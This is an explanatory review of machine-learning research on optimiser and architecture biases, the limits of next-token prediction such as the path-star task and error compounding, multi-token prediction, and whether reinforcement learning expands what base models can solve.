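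Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar rescaled losses. This loss measures how clearly a network separates the classes, which can differ even between networks that classify every training image correctly. They acknowledged that SGD would otherwise have done much better than guessing, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher losses.

Another problem, which Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, is that Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights between −1 and 1. These weights are so large that training almost stops once the network classifies every training image correctly. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guessed networks classified 82.8% of test images correctly. SGD reached 83.6% from the large starting weights, but 96.3% from standard ones. Starting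 SGD from guessed networks that already fit the training images improved nearly all of those networks.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Extra width improved networks trained with SGD but hardly improved those found by guessing, so the benefit came from the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse with guessing and no better with SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful with larger datasets.

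Guessing takes exponentially longer as the training set grows, so these experiments used at most 32 images. Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a method from molecular simulation to larger datasets and found that typical networks with a low training loss often generalised at least as well as trained ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, and tested dataset sizes in between.

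They used networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, and estimated how many of these networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their program moves at random from one network to another, changing a few weights at a time, and is less likely to accept a move to a network whose combination it has already visited often. They corrected for this lower acceptance rate to estimate how common each combination is. The longest run took 645 hours.

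The table gives test accuracy for their basic network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training images. In this table, each gradient descent step used all the training images.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
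| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap was also smaller with 600 images than with 30 for a wider network, a deeper network, and SGD with small batches. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and the architecture's bias accounts for more of the result as data increase.

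The gap in accuracy shrinks partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With 30 MNIST images, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent therefore still made a substantial difference at 600 images. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) think that volume can explain much of generalisation, but they accept in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that gradient descent has additional biases towards it.

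### Solutions that differ in kind

An optimiser can also affect properties of a model that a test on data similar to the training data would miss. Suppose a model predicts *y* as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and *y* are equal in every training example. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. If the weights start at 0.2 and 0.1, gradient descent with small steps changes both by the same amount and ends at 0.55 and 0.45. Another optimiser might multiply each weight's step by the square of that weight. The larger weight then changes faster, and training ends at about 0.84 and 0.16. On an input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the first model predicts 0.55 and the second predicts about 0.84.

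Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose optimisers for such effects as well as for speed. They discuss a family of optimisers that includes the one in this example. When a model has many weights, these optimisers tend to leave most of them close to zero, so a developer can delete those weights with little effect on the model. They also make training slower and harder to tune.

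In their own experiments, Pascanu and colleagues compared Shampoo, an optimiser that takes into account how changing one parameter affects the gradient of another, with AdamW and SGD, which don't. Small networks learned three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with AdamW or SGD, even though all three started from the same parameters. Shampoo's networks also represented the images in fewer dimensions, which the researchers think reduces interference between tasks.

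In another test, a network trained on images of the digits 0 and 1, then only on images of 2 and 3, and so on. The final network was accurate only on the last pair when trained with the optimiser Adam, but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo. The order of the data also matters, since a network that sees all ten digits mixed together throughout training does not normally lose accuracy in this way.

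Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method, and none of them involves a language model. The examples are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding of a nearly constant gap between the losses of models trained with different optimisers, since two models can predict similar text equally well but forget different things during later training.

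Pascanu and colleagues accept that developers could get the same effects by changing the architecture instead of the optimiser. Their sparse optimiser reworks a method that raised each parameter to a power inside the network. Whether a bias belongs to the architecture or the optimiser is therefore partly a matter of description. The choice still matters in practice, because a developer who fine-tunes an existing model can change the optimiser but usually not the architecture.

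### What gradient descent selects in next-token prediction

The image classifiers in these experiments could reach zero training error, but a next-token predictor's loss cannot fall below the entropy of its data. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) works out which solution gradient descent approaches among the many that reach this limit.

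In his model, each context *c* has an embedding *h*, a fixed list of numbers that training does not change. The model gives each token *z* a score, called a logit, by multiplying these numbers by the token's weights *w* and adding up the results. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$q(z \mid c) = \frac{e^{\,w_z \cdot h_c}}{\sum_{v} e^{\,w_v \cdot h_c}}.$$

The training data contain a limited number of distinct contexts, and only some tokens follow each one. For the loss to approach the entropy, some set of weights must reproduce the relative frequencies of those tokens in all the contexts at once. Some set of weights must also give those tokens equal logits and every other token a lower one. Both conditions hold if, for example, no context's embedding is a weighted sum of the others.

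Thrampoulidis proves that gradient descent then matches the difference between two occurring tokens' logits to the logarithm of their relative frequency:

$$(w_z - w_{z'}) \cdot h_c \;\to\; \log \frac{p(z \mid c)}{p(z' \mid c)}.$$

If token A follows a context 70% of the time and token B 30%, the difference between their logits approaches 0.85 during training. A third token, C, that never follows should have a probability of zero, which no finite logit can produce, so the weights keep growing and the loss approaches the entropy without reaching it. The weights could grow in many directions with this result, but gradient descent approaches the one that separates the tokens that occur from those that don't by the widest margin, relative to the size of the weights.

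The choice affects predictions for new contexts. Suppose this context is the only one in the data, and its embedding is (1, 0). The weights on the second number don't affect the training loss, so they could have any value. If they start at zero, gradient descent leaves them there. In a new context with the embedding (0.5, 0.9), the model will then split its probability about 60 to 40 between A and B and give C almost none. Different weights on the second number could make C almost certain with the same training loss.

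The theorem does not directly describe real language models, because they learn their embeddings during training and most long contexts never recur. But it does prove that gradient descent can determine which solution a model learns when the next-token loss alone does not.

### What a model of planetary orbits extrapolates

Pretraining also creates an inductive bias for whatever the model learns next. How a model generalizes from a few fine-tuning examples of a new task depends on what it learned before. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a model that predicts sequences well has learned the process that generated them.

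The inductive bias probe tests whether a pretrained model uses a hypothesised hidden state, such as the board position that results from a list of moves, when it learns something new. The model is fine-tuned separately on many small datasets in which the correct answer depends only on that state. If it extrapolates from the state, each fine-tuned version should make the same prediction for inputs that share a state, and often make different predictions for inputs that don't. A linear probe can show only that a model's activations contain the state, not whether the model uses it to learn.

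In the main experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million sequences of coordinates for planets and their suns in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position in new solar systems, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and its predictions often differed between orbits whose states were very similar.

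They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model predicted forces in our own solar system poorly after training on 1% of them. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true state predicted the forces well, and the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

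This result calls for caution because the coordinates may contain too little information to work out the size of the force. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. The comparison model received the masses directly. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas do not even include the distance, which the model could have worked out from the coordinates. The strange formulas are also weak evidence that the model was applying five strange laws, since a search program can produce an odd formula whenever predictions are inaccurate.

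A more basic objection is that the pretraining task never required Newton's law. Without forces between planets, each planet follows a fixed ellipse, and Kepler could predict such orbits long before Newton explained them. A model can therefore have a very low loss without representing forces. This supports the conclusion that a model can predict accurately without representing the underlying law, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to what a model would learn from data it could not predict without that law. The model was also trained only on coordinates, unlike a language model trained on physics textbooks.

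Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves chose a legal move at least about 90% of the time. They then gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the models on a few labelled games. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The same network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the transformer rely more on the board.

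Further tests suggested that the models instead grouped boards by their legal moves. The models made more similar predictions for two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The legal moves are what matter for predicting the next move, but this grouping carried over to tasks where it was unhelpful.

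Architecture made a difference too. In a simpler task, the models tracked a position on a line with five places. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures, and a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although every model's top prediction was always a legal move. Models with better scores on Othello boards also learned related tasks better, such as judging which player had more pieces.

### Is a simple rule the right one?

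The preference for simple rules is well established for small networks. It appears before any training, and weakening it makes generalisation worse. There is also good evidence that gradient descent adds a useful bias when training data are scarce. How strong either bias is in a large language model is much less certain, because nobody can sample random networks of that size until one fits trillions of tokens. (A shortcut can also win because of how teacher forcing presents the data, which is a different mechanism.)

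Simplicity for a network also differs from simplicity for a person. "The inputs differ" (XOR) is a short, natural rule, yet it was the rarest of all 16 in the small network, which would nearly always learn OR from the three examples. If the person who chose the examples had XOR in mind, OR would give the wrong answer for the missing case. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar problem because it depends on the programming language. An architecture, like a language, makes some rules short and others long, and nothing guarantees that it matches the concepts people use. Newton's law is short for someone who already thinks in terms of mass, distance and force, but a network that receives only coordinates would first have to construct those quantities.

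Developers can bring a model's inductive biases closer to the right rule by building suitable concepts into the model. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data by using a network whose architecture already included Newton's laws of motion. This approach requires developers to know much of the right rule in advance.

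## Why can training miss a solution that would lower its own loss?

Gradient descent may fail to find a better predictor even when the network can represent it and it would have a lower loss. People often confuse this problem with a better-known objection to language models, that small errors add up as a model generates text. That objection assumes the model has learned to predict each token fairly well, but a model that missed the better solution never learned to do so.

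### Do errors compound?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that each token a model generates has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. His slides, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes, give the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct as

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 500-token answer has about a 0.7% chance of being entirely correct. That chance halves with about every 70 additional tokens, or about every 700 if the error rate is 0.1%.

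The arithmetic is right, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it relies on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun's slides state the assumption of independence, and he called it a strong one in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

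Dropping these assumptions can change the result greatly. Suppose all the errors occur in one-tenth of the answers, with 50 errors in each of those. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of the answers are entirely correct. Or suppose a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance at each token of getting back on track. It then has about a 91% chance of being on track at the 500th token.

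Whether a model recovers from a mistake depends on the task and the system around it. A program that checks each step of a proof can reject a faulty step and have the model try again. Without such a check, a model may build on its own wrong guess as if it were evidence. Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with length in systems that include a checker, to test whether LeCun's formula fits better than one that allows recovery.

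### Longer examples also teach more

The error rate *e* can also vary, because it depends on training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied this in imitation learning, where a model learns to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions. Language modelling has the same form, with tokens as the actions.

Older theory suggested that imitation gets much harder as tasks get longer, since one early mistake can put the model in situations that the expert never encountered. Let *R* be the largest total reward for a task of *H* steps, *n* the number of recorded demonstrations and |Π| the number of candidate models from which training chooses. Leaving out constants, the older limit on how far the model falls short of the expert was

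$$\frac{R\,H\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

Foster and colleagues prove that the factor *H* disappears from the limit when training minimises log loss and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 500 steps, the older limit is about 7 times the largest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing, while the new limit is about 1.4% of that reward.

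The improvement comes from considering whole sequences instead of single steps. A candidate that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 at each step has a loss of about 5 nats on a 500-step demonstration, so training can easily reject it in favour of a better one. Small flaws at each step add up, which makes errors likely in long answers but also makes flawed candidates easy to detect in long examples. If the total loss per demonstration averages 0.05 nats, the model reproduces all of the expert's actions with a probability of at least 95%, however long the demonstration is.

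The guarantee holds only if the expert's behaviour is among the candidates and the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If each step has its own parameters, the factor *H* returns. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range as the task gets longer. If rewards can add up over the steps and the expert acts partly at random, as human writers do, longer tasks can again become much harder unless mistakes are recoverable.

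In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

### Tests that a loss minimiser would pass

Cao and Vempala prove a related result about text. They consider yes-or-no tests applied to the opening of a genuine document and the *k* tokens that follow. For example, a test might flag passages whose brackets don't match. If it flags 1% of genuine continuations and 11% of the model's, its advantage, α, is 0.1.

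Cao and Vempala prove that making the passages flagged by such a test less probable reduces the loss by at least α²/(4*k*) nats per token. So if no available change reduces the loss by that much, no such test exists. The improved model must contain both the original network and the test, which makes it slightly larger. Their procedure therefore trains networks of two sizes, without needing to know the test, and keeps the smaller one if the larger one barely improves on it.

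They prove that minimising the next-token loss in this way produces, with at least 90% probability, a model that passes every test of a given size to within a chosen margin. They use a recurrent network, the family that includes LSTMs. Its size grows only polynomially with *k* and does not depend on document length.

The guaranteed reduction in loss can be tiny. For an advantage of 0.1 on passages of 100 tokens, it is only 0.000025 nats per token, so a model very close to the minimum loss might still have an easily visible flaw. The theorem's limit on running time also grows faster than exponentially with *k*, which is how the result can be consistent with the difficulty of factoring. A small test can check an answer by multiplying two primes, and a model that always passes it must be able to factor, but the theorem allows the model an impractical amount of time to do so. The tests always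 start from genuine text, so they do not measure what happens after the model has written many pages itself.

Both theorems assume that training finds the network with the lowest loss, or one close to it. In practice, training uses gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find such a network.

### The path-star task

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple task on which gradient descent fails. A path-star graph has a start node with several arms of equal length. The model receives the graph's edges in random order, the start node and the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them. For example, suppose the edges are

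8→2, 7→3, 9→4, 5→8, 3→9, 7→5.

If the start is 7 and the goal is 2, the answer is 7, 5, 8, 2. The easiest way to find it is to work backwards: 8 leads to 2, 5 leads to 8, and 7 leads to 5.

Under teacher forcing, a model can predict most of the answer without doing this. When it has to predict 8, it has already received the correct 5, so it only needs to find the edge that begins with 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintentional cues. The shortcut fails only at the first step, where several edges begin with 7 and the model has to look ahead to the goal.

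The researchers trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, a small Mamba network and GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model already trained on ordinary text. All three did no better than chance on new graphs. With five arms, they found the right path 19% to 20% of the time. But they had learned the shortcut almost perfectly. Given a random first step, they followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

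A model that assigns equal probability to the five possible first nodes has a loss of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, on the first step. The graph and the goal determine the correct node, so the lowest possible loss is zero, and the models had at least 2.3 bits of avoidable loss on this token. They had not reached the kind of minimum that Cao and Vempala's theorem assumes, because a short program that checks whether a path ends at the goal would have flagged 80% of their answers.

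### Why gradient descent does not find the solution

A network that looks ahead has a lower next-token loss than one that guesses, so a network that fully minimised the loss would not guess. Training can still fail to find the look-ahead solution, and more data of the same kind does not fix this. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small transformers on a continuous supply of new graphs, which prevented memorisation, but the models still failed.

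Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to a lack of useful feedback. Once the model has learned the shortcut, a simple rule that gradient descent finds quickly, it learns nothing about looking ahead from predicting the later nodes, and only the first step still provides feedback. To predict that step, the model has to trace the whole arm back from the goal, and one wrong link usually makes its answer no better than a guess. A partly correct method therefore does not reduce the loss, so gradient descent cannot reach the correct one through gradual improvements. For example, if the network could perform any of ten operations at each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations might work.

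The first step is hard to learn even without the shortcut. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, which left no shortcut to learn, accuracy on five-arm graphs was still 19%. The shortcut matters because it removes the feedback that the other nodes could have provided.

### Changes that make the task learnable

Writing the answer backwards makes the task easy. Each node on the way back from the goal has only one possible predecessor, so each prediction requires a single lookup. Another change keeps the forward order but replaces the earlier answer tokens with a meaningless symbol during training, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The table gives the percentage of correct paths when each arm has four steps.

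| Training | Model | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Small transformer | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| Ordinary | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Earlier answer tokens hidden | Small transformer | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier answer tokens hidden | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Answer reversed | Small transformer | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Answer reversed | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

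With the earlier tokens hidden, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal before the others, which suggests that it had discovered the backward method on its own. The small transformer mostly failed to learn the task this way.

Reversing the answer requires knowing which order is easier. Multi-token prediction is a more general method that adds output layers, called heads, to predict tokens further ahead from the same internal state. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on graphs with two arms. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% as the data and model size increased. With one extra head, accuracy reached 100% after 500,000 examples, even though the model still used only its ordinary next-token head to write the answer.

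They also worked out how this happens in a simplified two-layer transformer, using a graph with two arms of two steps each. The extra head has to predict the goal, which trains the first layer to find the goal in the input. The second layer can then learn to look up the node that leads to it. Under ordinary training, neither layer gets useful feedback until the other works. Extra heads don't necessarily change the best next-token prediction, but they can make it easier for training to find the solution that produces it.

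Multi-token prediction also helped on problems without this shortcut. In a binary tree, where the path can branch at every node, ordinary training improved with more data but still did worse than multi-token prediction in most comparisons. On 3-SAT, a logic problem of finding values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, a number puzzle, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

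Multi-token prediction is not always enough. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed with four heads on graphs with five arms and a path length of five. Of the methods tested, only training the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved these graphs. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), models that learned to predict their own next internal state solved nearly all the path-star graphs tested.

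### Is planning the difficulty?

Frydenlund disputes that the path-star task reveals a general weakness in next-token prediction. Small changes to the data made the task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing. Mixing arms of different lengths was enough, as was asking for a path to a node partway along an arm, or training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs. Randomly hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens also worked.

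Several of these changes leave the shortcut available, so removing it isn't necessary for training to succeed. Frydenlund argues that the changes work because they provide easier versions of the same problem. A model that can trace an arm back two steps needs to learn only one more repetition to trace it back three. The original task never includes these intermediate problems.

Another experiment suggests that choosing an arm is not the hard part. Before answering, the model had to list the first node of every arm alongside the last. It learned to name the nodes on one side of the list but usually could not match them with the nodes on the other, although matching them only requires following each arm to its end. The model solved the task in only 4 of 80 training runs.

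Frydenlund concludes that the failure is fragile and unlikely to be as severe in more complex tasks. Text contains problems of many lengths and levels of difficulty, which supports this view. But all of Frydenlund's remedies became unreliable on larger graphs, and even the largest graph had only five arms, so these results do not show that next-token training can teach a model to look far ahead.

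### Does the failure persist at scale?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how many steps ahead models of different sizes can learn to look without writing out intermediate steps. A model had to name only the first node on the path. Each model they trained saw only graphs whose arms were one length, so it could not progress from easier graphs to harder ones. They counted a length as learned if the model did clearly better than chance with at least one of the tested numbers of arms.

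| Model | Training on the task | Longest path learned (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | examples in the prompt only | 7 |

The small transformer could look only three steps ahead, which also explains why Bachmann and Nagarajan saw complete failure, since the shortest arms in their main experiments had four steps. Much larger models did better with many arms but could look only a few steps further ahead. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better.

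The difficulty lies more in discovering the method than in carrying it out. Fine-tuning directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never raised accuracy above chance, but GPT-4o fine-tuned on shorter paths did better than chance on paths of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when their training data mixed easy and hard searches.

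Writing out the reasoning removes almost all of the difficulty. When the training examples included the steps from the goal back to the start, models solved paths of 20 steps after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also trained the small transformer on written steps and then gradually removed them, so that it had to do those steps internally. It learned to look six steps ahead on graphs with two arms, twice as far as before, though this ability did not fully extend to more complex graphs.

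A model that has not trained on path-star graphs can do worse than random guessing. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 16 attempts at each of 50 graphs with 25 arms and solved none of them. Choosing the first step at random and then following that arm would have solved about half of the graphs in the same number of attempts. The model failed because its existing way of finding paths concentrated its probability on a wrong arm.

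### Looking ahead in ordinary text

In real text, the useful feedback is rarely all in one token, so we cannot infer from the path-star results how much ordinary language models lose. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model trained on novels would struggle to plan plot twists. It could learn to predict the resolution from the events before it, without learning that the author chose those events to make the resolution possible. They acknowledge they have not tested this.

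Large models trained with multi-token prediction provide better evidence. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) compared them with next-token models that had the same number of parameters. With 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another. The smallest models did worse with multi-token prediction. On multiple-choice questions about ordinary language, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four was slightly harmful. Predicting two tokens helped on school mathematics problems early in training, but the effect reversed with more training.

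Developers now use multi-token prediction in leading open models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 (Teoh, 2026, *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*). Its popularity doesn't by itself show that it improves planning, because the extra heads also speed up text generation by proposing several tokens at once for the main model to check.

Teoh also found that the extra heads can interfere with next-token prediction. Let *p* be an extra head's forecast for some later token, *q* the forecast that the main head makes for the same token once it has read everything before it, and *x* the actual token, written as a probability of 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The signal that trains the extra head depends on

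$$p - x = (p - q) + (q - x).$$

The term *p* − *q* moves the extra head towards the main head's better-informed forecast. The term *q* − *x* is mostly noise when the main head is accurate. For example, if two tokens are equally likely, a perfect forecast of 0.5 always differs from the outcome by 0.5. Removing *q* − *x* from the signal to the extra heads and the layers they share with the main head lowered the next-token loss at every model size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

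Language models can also learn to look ahead without extra heads. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to take the noun into account before it writes the article. The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" where it was needed. Its activations already represented "accountant" before it wrote the article, and suppressing that representation made "an" less likely.

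The same models rarely planned further ahead. The larger ones completed rhyming couplets with a rhyme more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that they wrote the line to lead up to it. Earlier research had found such planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the word "rabbit" and then wrote a line that could end with it. Choosing between "a" and "an" requires looking only one word ahead, and text contains many examples of this choice. These may provide the easy cases that Frydenlund's account requires, though comparing models of different sizes cannot show how the ability arose during training.

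## How much of current models' ability comes from next-token prediction?

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. An internal version of Astra had earlier found ten results at a cost of about $2,000 in tokens, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That version of Astra also wrote out each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

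Nobody had written these proofs before, so the training text cannot have contained them. That does not show that prediction produced the ability to find them, because OpenAI's reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives most of the credit to prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. An earlier essay, *An Alien Mind*, describes OpenAI's first successes with reasoning models in 2023 as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form chains of thought.

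Testing this account requires both a finished model and its base model. Outsiders don't have both for the model behind the October results, so researchers have tested smaller models for which both versions are public.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

These tests concern tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. In a common version of the training, the model first writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the group's average:

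$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This number is the answer's advantage. Finally, the program adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model never sees anyone else's solutions, so it can learn only from its own successes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce a right answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

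### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

A higher score after this training could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves more reliably what it could already solve occasionally. To tell the two apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

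$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A benchmark score is an average over problems. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves four-fifths of the problems 80% of the time and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80% |

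The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

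With enough attempts, a model might reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because the code had to pass every test.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in their base models. On a set of hard competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model could. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though this check covered only two problems. Reduced randomness does not fully explain why the trained model solved a narrower range of problems, since raising its temperature did not close the gap with the base model.

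Part of the improvement in single-attempt scores after reinforcement learning may come from models learning to present their answers properly, which has little to do with reasoning. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer base model, also describes frequent formatting errors and scores that change substantially with the quality and length of the examples in the prompt.

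### Getting similar results without further training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce similar results. Karan and Du tested this with their method of rewriting parts of an answer, which favours answers to which the model assigns a high probability as a whole. The method builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and attempts ten rewrites after each block. They compared it with reinforcement learning by testing both on competition mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that specialises in mathematics.

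| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On mathematics, sampling at low temperature, which also improved the chess models, achieved two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and Karan and Du's method achieved 87%. Their method did better than the model trained with reinforcement learning on programming, which that training had not covered. It also stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, eventually matching the base model's pass@k, while the trained model levelled off.

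The method generates about nine times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling, while a model improved by reinforcement learning does not need the extra tokens. On programming, the method beat reinforcement learning by 59.8 points with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but this most dramatic result is less impressive than it looks. The model had already gone through post-training, and reinforcement learning on mathematics had reduced its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%. A successor, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), uses the same three small models, so it does not show whether sampling could also replace the much longer reinforcement learning of leading models.

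### Training that goes beyond the base model

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning could eventually overtake the base model. They did find an improvement from distillation, in which a model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the base model at every number of attempts.

More optimistic studies have since appeared. Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve, and studies that found improvements by judging the reasoning as well as the final answer.

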